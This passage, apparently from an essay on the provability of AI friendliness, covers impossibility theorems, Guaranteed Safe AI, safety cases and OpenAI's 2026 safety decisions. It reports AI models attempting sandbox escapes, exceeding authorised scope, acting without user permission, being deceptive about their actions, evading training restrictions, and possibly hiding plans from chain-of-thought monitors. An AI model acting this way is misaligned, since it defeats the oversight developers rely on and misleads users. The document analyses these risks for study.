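Jilk doubted that proofs about intentions could fill this gap. He imagined an AI component with two possible outputs, G for "choose a good action" and B for "choose a bad action". The developers build it to always output G and can easily prove that it does. The AI then has provably good intentions, but its actions depend on how the rest of the system responds to G.

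A more detailed goal has a similar weakness. Engineers might tell an AI never to kill a human and define killing by listing weapons and poisons, but the list would never be complete. If they told it never to cause a death, they would have to define "cause".

This is a serious objection to the Singularity Institute's 2010 hope of guaranteeing what an agent is trying to do. The AI that poisoned the town had a suitable goal but a false belief about a tank. In Jilk's example, the goal itself may have no useful connection to the world, so a proof about it would not protect anyone.

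Jilk concluded that researchers should stop using words such as "guarantee" and "ensure" about the results of general AI. His case for the outcome claim rests on the limits of science rather than on his theorem. It is still convincing, and the Institute had already accepted much of it. He still thought that careful design could improve the odds of a good outcome.

### Five kinds of impossibility

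By 2021 there were enough results of this kind to classify. Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, sorted them into five groups:

- *Deduction* covers the limits of proof and computation, such as the theorems of Gödel, Rice and Löb.
- *Indistinguishability* covers cases where different causes produce the same evidence. A chess player who loses may want to win and play badly, or want to lose and play well. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed that behaviour alone can't separate preferences from methods of planning, even if observers favour simple explanations.
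- *Induction* covers the difficulty of choosing between the many theories that fit a limited set of observations.
- *Trade-offs* arise when several desirable properties can't all hold at once. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that this is true of voting systems.
- *Intractability* covers problems that have a solution but would take too much time or memory to solve, like checking every reading from 300 sensors.

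The survey is useful partly because Yampolskiy co-wrote it and so helped assess his own work. It rates his uncontrollability result as proved only "under degenerate conditions". Brcic and Yampolskiy wrote that the proof covers only explicit control and holds for any sufficiently complex agent, including a human. It holds even for self-control, since a person who orders himself to disobey can't comply either. They called for more research on the other three kinds of control.

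One of the results Brcic and Yampolskiy added themselves concerns copies of a self-interested AI. If somebody accidentally duplicates such an AI, both copies want the same scarce resource, so neither can perfectly control the other. They only sketched a proof, and they noted that the copies could cooperate if each valued all agents of its type. The result doesn't apply to an AI whose goal is the good of humanity, because that AI would not be self-interested in their sense.

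Brcic and Yampolskiy concluded that nobody can ever obtain a 100% guarantee of safety, because proof has limits and because nobody knows the axioms of the physical world. Ignorance of those axioms is a good reason to accept the outcome claim. The limits of proof establish less than Brcic and Yampolskiy suggested, because proofs about particular programs are still possible. The two thought probabilistic guarantees were attainable but did not know how high a probability would be enough.

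### Programs that a trusted checker must miss

Engineers can avoid Rice's theorem with a checker that sometimes answers "unknown". Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, proved a limit that applies to checkers of this kind. They used three definitions:

- A system is *accurate* if it never gives a wrong answer. It may decline to answer.
- A group of people *trust* a system if they assume that it is accurate.
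- A system has *human-level reasoning* if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

They showed that no system can have all three properties. In the simplest version of the proof, A is a checker that contains no randomness and always finishes. A programmer writes a program, G, with these instructions:

1. Ask A whether G always stops.
2. If A answers "yes", loop for ever.
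3. Otherwise, stop.

If A answered "yes", G would loop forever and A would be wrong. If A is accurate, it therefore never answers "yes", so G stops. People who trust A can conclude that G stops, but A can never give that answer.

The people in this proof don't necessarily reason better than A. Their conclusion depends on A being accurate, and if it isn't, G may run for ever. A similar puzzle works on humans. Suppose somebody asks Alice, "Will you answer 'no' to this question?" She can't correctly answer "yes" or "no". Bob trusts her never to give a wrong answer, so he can work out that she will stay silent and that the correct answer is "no". He can answer the question when Alice can't only because the question is about her.

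Panigrahy and Sharan did not claim that humans are superior overall. They distinguished their result from an older argument by the philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose, who held that human mathematicians have insights no computer can have.

The result also applies to tests for harm, if the checker always finishes and does no harm itself. A programmer could write a program that runs the checker on its own code and hurts somebody only if the checker returns "harmless". An accurate checker can never approve this program, so the program never hurts anyone.

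Setting a time limit doesn't remove the difficulty. A program can run A to predict whether the program will still be running after T steps, then stop if A outputs "yes" and run forever otherwise. If A output "yes" quickly, the program would stop before the limit and A would be wrong. An accurate A must therefore use almost T steps or output "unknown". People who trust A need only a short proof that the program will still be running, and the proof is no longer for a trillion steps than for a thousand. This weakens the reply that such theorems don't matter because real computers are finite.

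Panigrahy and Sharan also considered randomized checkers. They required the checker's probability of answering "halts" to be within 0.25 of the program's actual probability of halting. Even with this margin, they found a program that provably halts at least 99% of the time but on which the checker never gives an answer. Engineers could train a new checker to handle that program, but someone could then write another program that defeats the new checker.

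Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledged that these are worst cases, and a checker could still solve a vast number of useful problems. Their theorem is also about accuracy rather than friendliness, since an accurate AI might correctly explain how to poison a reservoir. It makes the general-test claim more specific by identifying, for each trusted checker, a harmless program that the checker must fail to recognize as harmless. But people who rightly trust the checker know that this program is harmless before they run it, so the theorem does not support the prior-knowledge claim.

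### Undecidable does not mean misaligned

*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues, 2026), published in PNAS Nexus that April, claimed to prove the much stronger result that perfect alignment is mathematically impossible for sufficiently general AI. The group, which includes Hector Zenil of King's College London, assumed that such an AI could carry out any computation and would be subject to Gödel's theorem. They concluded that its behaviour would be undecidable and irreducible, meaning that people would have no general shortcut for predicting it. They argued that a central controller would not solve the problem because it would be another agent with the same limits.

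They described their proof as an application of the halting problem. That can support the claim that no method can always tell whether an agent will do harm. But this doesn't imply that any particular agent will do harm, so the conclusion that misalignment is inevitable needs a further step. An AI's ability to carry out any computation also doesn't make everything it does unpredictable. Python can express any computation, but anybody who knows Python can predict what a one-line program that prints "hello" will do.

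Undecidability in Gödel's sense can even imply that an agent is safe. Suppose a fixed program controls an agent in a simulated world, and harm is some definite event in the simulation. If the agent ever did harm, running the simulation up to that moment would prove it. So if a formal system able to check such calculations can neither prove nor disprove that the agent does harm, the agent never does, although the system can't prove this.

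Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues proposed accepting misalignment and using many AIs with different goals, so that no single one could dominate. They ran two sets of debates on ten ethical topics and analysed 1,029 comments. In one set, a human challenged commercial chatbots with provocative arguments. In the other, they used two small open models, Mistral-OpenOrca and TinyLlama, to try to change the positions of other open models. The commercial systems mostly stayed within a narrow range of views, while the open models changed position more often and produced more varied ideas.

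The experiment shows that some chatbots are easier to sway than others. It doesn't test the theorem, and a wider range of opinions in a debate is weak evidence that a mixture of powerful AIs would protect people. The proposal is also meant to replace alignment, but it relies on cooperation among the AIs most aligned with human interests, so alignment would still have to succeed at least partly.

### What it costs to restrict the machines

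Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same mathematics. They accepted that no test can determine whether an arbitrary AI is aligned, but recommended building AIs from parts with proven properties. Every AI built this way has a given property if all the parts have it and every permitted way of joining them preserves it.

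A neural network with a finite number of layers is an example of a program that always finishes, because each layer performs a fixed amount of arithmetic. Safety is harder to preserve when parts are combined. A cleaning robot can safely pour either bleach or ammonia into an empty bucket, but pouring in one after the other produces a poisonous gas.

For alignment, Melo and colleagues assumed that somebody had written a judge J, a program that examines an input i and an output o and decides whether the output is acceptable. The system calculates its output and then applies this rule:

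- If J accepts o, return o.
- If J rejects o, return a default output that J accepts.

The finished system always satisfies J, even if nobody understands the network inside it. The chess program that replaces illegal moves works the same way. If J captured what people meant by friendly behaviour, this would refute the prior-knowledge claim for such systems.

But nobody has written such a judge for human values, and Melo and colleagues acknowledged that defining it would be the main difficulty in practice. The system also needs an acceptable default for every situation. Doing nothing may be safe for a laundry robot but not for an autopilot flying toward a mountain. Even if the default is safe, the system becomes less useful the more often it has to return that default.

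Jilk had proposed a similar filter in 2016 and saw two more difficulties. The rules must stop the AI from tampering with the filter. They must also cover any successor the AI builds, and no algorithm can check every possible successor. The AI could install the same filter in each successor, but then they would all need the same kinds of inputs and outputs.

In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), an earlier version of the article, Melo, Máximo and colleagues considered agents that call a language model repeatedly. A language model generates text in small pieces, and its developers can make it stop after a fixed number of them. But an agent that keeps calling the model may never stop, and a judge that examines one answer at a time may miss the harm that many answers do together. Melo and colleagues suggested a counter that forces the whole agent into a final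 state after a set number of steps.

Guaranteeing that a machine stops does not by itself make its alignment decidable, despite the title of the 2025 article. Rice's result also holds for programs that always stop, because they may have infinitely many possible inputs. Engineers can check every case only if they also limit the inputs, and even then a complete check may take far too long. Melo and colleagues gave 2^80 steps as an example of a practical limit. At a billion steps a second, one computer would take about 38 million years to perform that many steps, though a million such computers could do it in about 38 years.

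Forcing an AI to stop also reduces what it can do, since some useful work takes a long time. It doesn't limit how long the effects of the AI's actions last, because the AI could release a virus the day before it shuts down. Melo and colleagues recognised that making alignment decidable doesn't make an AI aligned, since a complete check might show that it isn't.

Alfonseca and colleagues had dismissed restricted programs as useless for superintelligence, which they expected to need a general programming language and the state of the world as input. Neural networks make this argument less convincing. A network can be very capable while performing a fixed number of steps for each output, and every real computer has a finite memory. Restricting machines in this way may therefore reduce their ability only slightly. It makes a complete check possible in principle, but engineers still need a much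 faster method and a suitable judge.

### What the results prove

None of these results proves the existence claim. The theorems based on Rice's theorem require that at least one program, possibly a very simple one, passes the test for good behaviour, and they don't rule out a powerful program passing too.

None of them proves the prior-knowledge claim either. A proof of it would have to cover every powerful AI and every way of studying one before it runs. Jilk explicitly allowed for proofs about individual agents, and Melo and colleagues described a method that would work if someone supplied the right judge. But nobody has used that method to show that a powerful AI is friendly, so the prior-knowledge claim could still be true.

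| Result | Scope | Claim supported |
|---|---|---|
| Yampolskiy: the "Disobey!" paradox | Any agent that must obey every order, including a human | None of the four; it rules out perfect obedience |
| Yampolskiy: the argument about delegated control | A superintelligence whose values differ from people's | None of the four; it shows a loss of control, not certain harm |
| Alfonseca and colleagues: no test for harm | All programs and inputs | General-test claim |
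| Jilk: no test for following rules | All policies, under rules that don't depend on later events | General-test claim |
| Jilk: the argument about prediction | Agents that act in the physical world | Outcome claim |
| Brcic and Yampolskiy: survey of impossibility results | Many kinds of system, with different assumptions | General-test and outcome claims |
| Panigrahy and Sharan: a program that the checker must miss | Every accurate checker that people trust | General-test claim |
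| Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues: undecidable behaviour | AIs able to carry out any computation | General-test claim; inevitable misalignment doesn't follow |
| Melo and colleagues: no test for arbitrary AIs | All programs | General-test claim |
| Melo and colleagues: a judge that filters outputs | Systems that always stop and have a correct judge and a safe default | None; it counts against the prior-knowledge claim if such a judge exists |

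## 2022 to 2026: trained networks and the assurance developers now give

The theorems leave open whether anyone can show that a particular powerful AI is friendly before running it. In 2006 Yudkowsky had answered that engineers can choose a design they understand, as chip makers and bridge builders do. But the most capable AIs of the 2020s are large neural networks, which nobody designed in that sense. Their developers designed the training procedure that produced them.

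### What training leaves unexplained

A neural network turns an input into an output by arithmetic, using a set of numbers called weights. Training is a way of finding weights that work. Take a network with a single weight, w, which multiplies its input by w. Suppose the input is 2, the correct output is 10 and w starts at 3. The network outputs 6, which is 4 too low. The training procedure calculates how quickly the squared error changes as w changes,

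2 × (6 − 10) × 2 = −16,

and then moves w a little in the direction that reduces the error. With a step size of 0.1, the new weight is

3 + 0.1 × 16 = 4.6,

and the output rises to 9.2. A few more steps bring w very close to 5. Nobody had to know why 5 was the right number.

A large language model, the kind of network behind ChatGPT, has billions of weights or more, and training adjusts all of them together. Its developers can look up every weight, but doing so doesn't show them what rules the model follows.

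In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic traced how one of the company's Claude models added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the rough size of the answer, while another computed the last digit, 5. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described carrying the one, as children learn to do at school.

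Nobody chose the model's method the way chip designers choose how their chip will multiply, so researchers had to discover it afterwards. The model's own explanation of it was wrong. Lindsey and colleagues found that their tools gave a satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. These networks are therefore only partly opaque, and better tools may make them less so.

Checking every input is no more practical than it was for the controller with 300 sensors. With a vocabulary of 100,000 words and word fragments, there are 10^500 possible prompts just 100 pieces long. But mathematicians can sometimes prove things about trained networks without trying every input. In 2017 researchers proved several properties of networks that advise aircraft how to avoid collisions, so training does not itself rule out proof. Those networks were tiny, though, with 300 internal units each,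 and the researchers could state exactly what advice would be wrong in a given situation.

Many recent models also write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they act, and developers monitor it for signs of trouble. This monitoring is useful only as long as the text reflects what the model will do. In early September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that the reasoning of its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, was harder to monitor than its predecessor's, according to Mediafax's *Cercetători concediați de OpenAI denunță riscurile legate de inteligența artificială*. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed warned its board that human supervisors could become unable to understand such text. OpenAI accused the three of improperly sharing sensitive information, which they disputed. One of its research managers nevertheless fully agreed with their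 recommendations about monitoring.

### Where the original proponents stand

In 2006, Yudkowsky warned that researchers might build a powerful AI out of working methods without understanding the whole, and he later came to believe that this was happening. His 2022 essay *AGI Ruin* still includes a thought experiment in which a textbook arrives from a hundred years in the future, containing the simple ideas that turned out to work. He thought people with that textbook could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. He was pessimistic because people don't have the textbook and may not survive the mistakes that would normally teach them those ideas.

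In a January 2024 strategy update, MIRI judged that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time and gave priority to policy and public communication. The articles on its publications list up to 2021 are mostly technical, on subjects such as logic and decision theory. The list has none from 2022 or 2023, and those from 2024 and 2025 are mainly about governance. One of the 2025 papers proposes an international agreement to prevent the "premature" creation of superintelligence, and that word suggests that creating it could be acceptable later.

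In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their thesis is limited to a superintelligence built "using anything remotely like current techniques" and with anything like the present understanding of AI, although the title sounds like a claim about every possible superintelligence.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers can train a system to be capable without being able to choose its goals. They compare training with evolution, which favoured ancestors who liked sweet, energy-rich food. While people could eat only what they found, liking sweetness usually led them to food that gave them energy. Their descendants then invented sucralose, which tastes sweet and provides almost no energy. A model might likewise learn to want something that goes along with helpfulness during training, then pursue it in other ways once it has more options. Hibbard's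 smiling faces raised the same problem in 2006, but Yudkowsky and Soares apply it to training in general.

Yudkowsky and Soares consider it "vanishingly unlikely" that goals produced this way would match human values. The sucralose example shows that a mismatch can happen, but not how likely it is. Adam Becker, reviewing their book in *The Atlantic*, complained that they had failed to make an evidence-based scientific case. Developers can also study a model's behaviour and retrain it, while evolution involved no such deliberate correction. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the decisive test comes only when a system is powerful enough to kill everyone, and that nobody can correct it after that.

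The man who rejected the impossibility claim in 2006 was asking governments in 2025 to stop anyone from trying to build a friendly superintelligence. He could consistently believe that one is possible and that almost every attempt with present methods would produce an unfriendly one. Both beliefs could be wrong, since the first still has no example and the second depends on how training works in systems that nobody has built.

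### Guaranteed Safe AI

Other researchers thought that people could still obtain guarantees, even for an AI they couldn't read. David Dalrymple and colleagues (2024), a group that included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, set out a programme in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. It has three parts:

- The *world model* is a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect the world.
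- The *safety specification* is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable.
- The *verifier* produces a proof, which others can check, that the AI meets the specification according to the world model.

The guarantee may be a probability. If W is the world model and S is the specification, the verifier might prove that

P(the results satisfy S, according to W) ≥ 1 − ε,

where ε is a small number.

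Suppose an AI controls an insulin pump. Insulin lowers a patient's blood sugar, and too much can be fatal. The world model describes how blood sugar responds to a dose, and the specification requires blood sugar to stay above 4 units. Before each dose, the verifier checks whether the AI's proposal meets the specification. If it doesn't, the pump gives a smaller dose that does. Nobody has to understand the network that makes the proposals. The judge that Melo and colleagues described is similar, but this verifier uses the world model to check the consequences of the AI's output as well as the output itself.

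This is a direct attempt to overcome the prior-knowledge claim. It also narrows the outcome claim by stating what the guarantee assumes about the world. How much protection it gives depends on all three parts.

#### The world model

Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argued that people won't get strong guarantees about what an AI does in the physical world. At best, he thought, they may get guarantees about rough approximations of its behaviour over short periods. He also pointed out that anyone can check a mathematical proof from a copy, whereas checking a guarantee about a machine requires inspecting the machine and its surroundings.

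The insulin pump shows how much this matters. Suppose the verifier proves that, according to the model, the chance of a dangerous drop in a year is at most one in 100,000. If there is also a 1% chance that the model doesn't fit this patient, the total risk could be as high as

0.00001 + 0.01 ≈ 1%.

A proof that reduced the first figure to one in a billion would make almost no difference.

Engineers can respond by making the model cautious. If they don't know how sensitive the patient is, they can assume only that each unit of insulin lowers blood sugar by between 1 and 4 units. A patient at 9 can then safely receive at most

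(9 − 4) / 4 = 1.25 units of insulin.

If the true effect is a drop of 2, the patient could have had 2.5 units, twice the dose that the cautious limit allows. If the engineers had to allow for a drop of up to 20, the limit would be 0.25 units, and the pump would be almost useless. Similarly, on a larger scale, a world model broad enough to cover everything people might do with an AI's advice might allow the AI to give hardly any.

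Dalrymple and colleagues expected AI to help build better models, and they allowed for models ranging in quality from learned simulations to ones that people have carefully checked. AI's help could reduce the labour, but people would still need a reason to trust an AI-written model of a world too complicated for them to describe themselves.

#### The specification

The pump's specification sets a lower limit for blood sugar but no upper one, so a pump that never gave any insulin would pass, and the patient could die. An engineer can correct this by adding an upper limit, because doctors know what healthy blood sugar is, but nobody has a comparable range for the good of humanity.

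People could specify limits for a power grid or a medical device without settling what a good future would be, and systems verified to stay within those limits might do a great deal of good. ARIA, a British government research agency, committed £59 million to a programme under Dalrymple that took this approach. But a verified controller for a power grid is not a Friendly AI in Yudkowsky's sense, and it wouldn't stop somebody else from building an unverified system with wider abilities.

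#### The verifier

The amount of work required has always been an obstacle to formal proof. The seL4 project, which verified the core of an operating system in 2009, took about 20 person-years to prove fewer than 10,000 lines of code correct. AI can now do some of this work, and a simple checker can confirm the result, much as Yudkowsky suggested in 2006.

*A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc et al., 2025) tested how well language models could write programs together with proofs that the programs met a formal specification. The models succeeded on 82% of the problems in Dafny, a language designed to make such proofs easier, but on only 27% in Lean, a more general proof language. On an earlier set of Dafny problems, the best success rate had risen from 68% to 96% in about a year. More capable models have probably improved on these figures since.

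This is good evidence that AI reduces the work needed to prove ordinary software correct. Secure software would help to confine a dangerous AI, because escapes often rely on bugs. But each problem in the test came with a specification. People still have to decide what to prove and whether the world model is accurate, which were already the harder parts of the programme.

### Safety cases and risk ratings

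Developers of the most powerful models offer assurance that falls short of proof. They test each model, rate its dangers, add safeguards and have begun to assemble the evidence into safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The method comes from industries where accidents can kill many people.

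Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, identified four arguments that a developer could make about catastrophic risk:

- The AI is incapable of causing a catastrophe.
- The AI might be capable of it, but control measures would prevent it.
- The AI could cause one despite the controls, but it is trustworthy enough not to.
- Credible AI advisers, themselves more capable than people, judge the system to be safe.

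Only the trustworthiness argument is about friendliness. Someone can argue that a weak or well-guarded AI is safe without knowing anything about its motives. These arguments become harder to make as systems grow more capable.

*Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out how OpenAI tracks its models' biological and chemical, cybersecurity and self-improvement capabilities. A model is rated "High" if it could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, and "Critical" if it could introduce unprecedented new ones. At High, OpenAI requires adequate safeguards before deployment, and at Critical it also requires them during development. In September 2026 it announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached Critical for cybersecurity, so it could no longer argue that the model was too limited to cause severe harm in that area. The rating measures what a model could do, not what it would do, a distinction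 Yudkowsky illustrated with his example of giant cheesecakes.

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines called "Towards safety cases for frontier AI training". They cover only reinforcement learning, the stage at which a model learns by receiving rewards for completing tasks. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI treats safety cases as "an aspirational north star". OpenAI conceded that they would be difficult to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI capability brings new complexity.

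The guidelines recommend that developers check training tasks for ways to cheat, so that training doesn't reward cheating. They also advise against letting automated graders see a model's chain of thought, because a model penalized for admitting to a bad plan might learn to carry out the plan without mentioning it. For AI agents, the guidelines recommend storing records of their actions that nobody can alter and connecting monitors that can stop a run automatically.

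In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi called this a good list but doubted that following all of it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced intelligence. He wanted attempted misbehavior to count as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it or the model abandoned it for strategic reasons. This matters for any argument about trustworthiness, because an AI that tries to escape and fails is safe only as long as its safeguards keep working.

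By November OpenAI was using safety cases in its own reviews. It still restricted its models heavily during training because, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), "we cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm". The company trains its most advanced models without live internet access and tests its barriers by having teams of its strongest models try to break out.

It also uses several layers of protection, so that one can catch what another misses. If three layers each miss one dangerous action in 100, and their failures are independent, all three will miss

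0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = one in a million.

But if one dangerous action in 1,000 exploits a weakness that all three layers share, the combined failure rate is about one in 1,000. An AI that understands its safeguards might look for such a weakness, and a developer can't multiply the layers' failure rates to calculate how often it would succeed.

### What tests can establish

A test result is evidence about the conditions of the test. If a model behaves well in n independent runs, a developer can be 95% confident that its failure rate under the same conditions is below about

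3 / n.

The developer would need about three million runs without a failure to show that the rate was below one in a million. Current models are far from that. Anthropic disclosed that its Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape from a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, in 1.5% of test runs, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is 'Broken'*. This figure counts attempts, whether or not they succeeded, and the rate in ordinary use may be very different. At a rate of 1.5%, the chance of at least one attempt in 100 independent runs would be 78%.

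Real use also differs from testing. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a model trained to work on tasks for long periods. During limited use within the company, employees saw new kinds of failure that existing tests had missed, and OpenAI paused access. It built new tests from these failures, added monitoring of the model's whole course of action and then restored limited access. A model may also recognise that it is being tested. OpenAI's training guidelines advise developers to measure how often this happens and to set a level at which they will stop.

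In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents worked together during a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI concluded that gradual deployment was valuable because it had revealed problems that the company could then fix. When David Robinson, who had overseen OpenAI's safety reports for 12 major launches, resigned that autumn, he argued instead that learning from failures after release "guarantees periodic failures", and that AI companies should operate more like nuclear power plants. Goertzel and Yudkowsky had disagreed about the same thing since 2010, but by 2026 there were real incidents to argue about, of which the July break-in was the most severe.

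Robinson's point is stronger for mistakes that nobody can undo. The July episode is a fair example of trial and error working as intended for smaller mistakes, but a developer who relies on trial and error has to know in advance whether the next mistake can be undone.

### The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but announced on 28 September that it had shelved the release. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and for telling users what work it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). In some tests, the model went ahead without asking the user's permission or used outside tools when this could be unsafe. It was also more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra about which actions it had taken.

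According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the new model was less prone to what OpenAI called laziness, a tendency to stop trying when a task becomes difficult. Jain described a trade-off between persistence and staying within limits. A persistent model that meets a locked door during a task may find another way in when the user would have wanted it to stop and ask.

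OpenAI hoped to train new models from the same base. It could change the training, run it again and test whether the behaviour had improved, whereas the designers of a chip that multiplies incorrectly can look for the faulty circuit and prove that the repaired version works. The regression also shows that good behaviour in one version doesn't automatically carry over to the next. MIRI had studied that problem for AIs that rewrite themselves, but here human developers made the changes.

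In one sense this is a success for testing, because OpenAI found the problem before the public had the model. Its monitors also worked, though slowly, in a separate incident on 20 September. A different model was supposed to have no internet access during training, but it found a gap in the restrictions and contacted a public chatbot. Mint reports that the monitors raised an alert after 15 minutes, and that the training run stopped about two and a half hours later.

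A model that exceeds its authority shows at most that some AI is not friendly, which nobody disputed. Such failures cannot establish the existence claim, however many there are, and they do not support the general-test claim, which would be just as true if every model OpenAI built behaved perfectly.

These failures do bear on the claim that nobody can show a powerful AI to be friendly before it runs. Developers could not tell from the design or the training procedure how GPT-6.1 Astra would behave, and learned it by running the model. A safety case built on such tests therefore doesn't refute the claim. Its aim is more modest, which is to run the AI in confinement and gather enough evidence to decide whether to give it more freedom. This works only if the confinement holds while people are still learning how the AI behaves. The failures are evidence about what developers can do now, but they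 don't show that better methods are impossible.

### Outside assessors and limits on capability

A developer that writes its own safety case has a commercial interest in the result. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations to examine its alignment work and safeguards. One of them, Apollo Research, planned to send a team of six for four months and to assess four claims, which are listed in thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*:

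- Training did not give models an incentive to work secretly against their developers.
- Strong tests do not bring out such behaviour.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Their reasoning would reveal it if they did.

If all four claims were true, they would make a reasonable case for trusting a model in its present uses. But a clean record of internal use is weak evidence if the models' reasoning would not have revealed an attempt. Much of the rest therefore depends on the last claim, which is also the claim most at risk if reasoning becomes harder to monitor. Another assessor, Goodfire, will look inside the networks, which could provide evidence that doesn't rely on what a model writes.

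Apollo can publish unfavourable findings, but OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions. thezvi welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that they had less access than Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September.

By December OpenAI's leaders were also proposing limits on capability. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argued that even a fully aligned system could escape human control if its abilities went far beyond what people can understand, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). They suggested that common standards should limit how far AI may surpass people, and that developers should demonstrate adequate safeguards before a model crosses each threshold. They wanted the criteria for the first threshold to focus on whether people can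 still monitor the model. Their concern is closer to Yampolskiy's question about control than to Yudkowsky's about friendliness.

OpenAI proposed to base the limits on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text, together with other tests. A lower score is better. If a model gives each correct next word a probability of 1/10, its perplexity is 10, and if the probability rises to 1/5, its perplexity falls to 5. Pachocki acknowledged that the scores are hard to compare between companies and don't capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify the scores OpenAI has published, because they come from its internal code. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits and what part governments would play.
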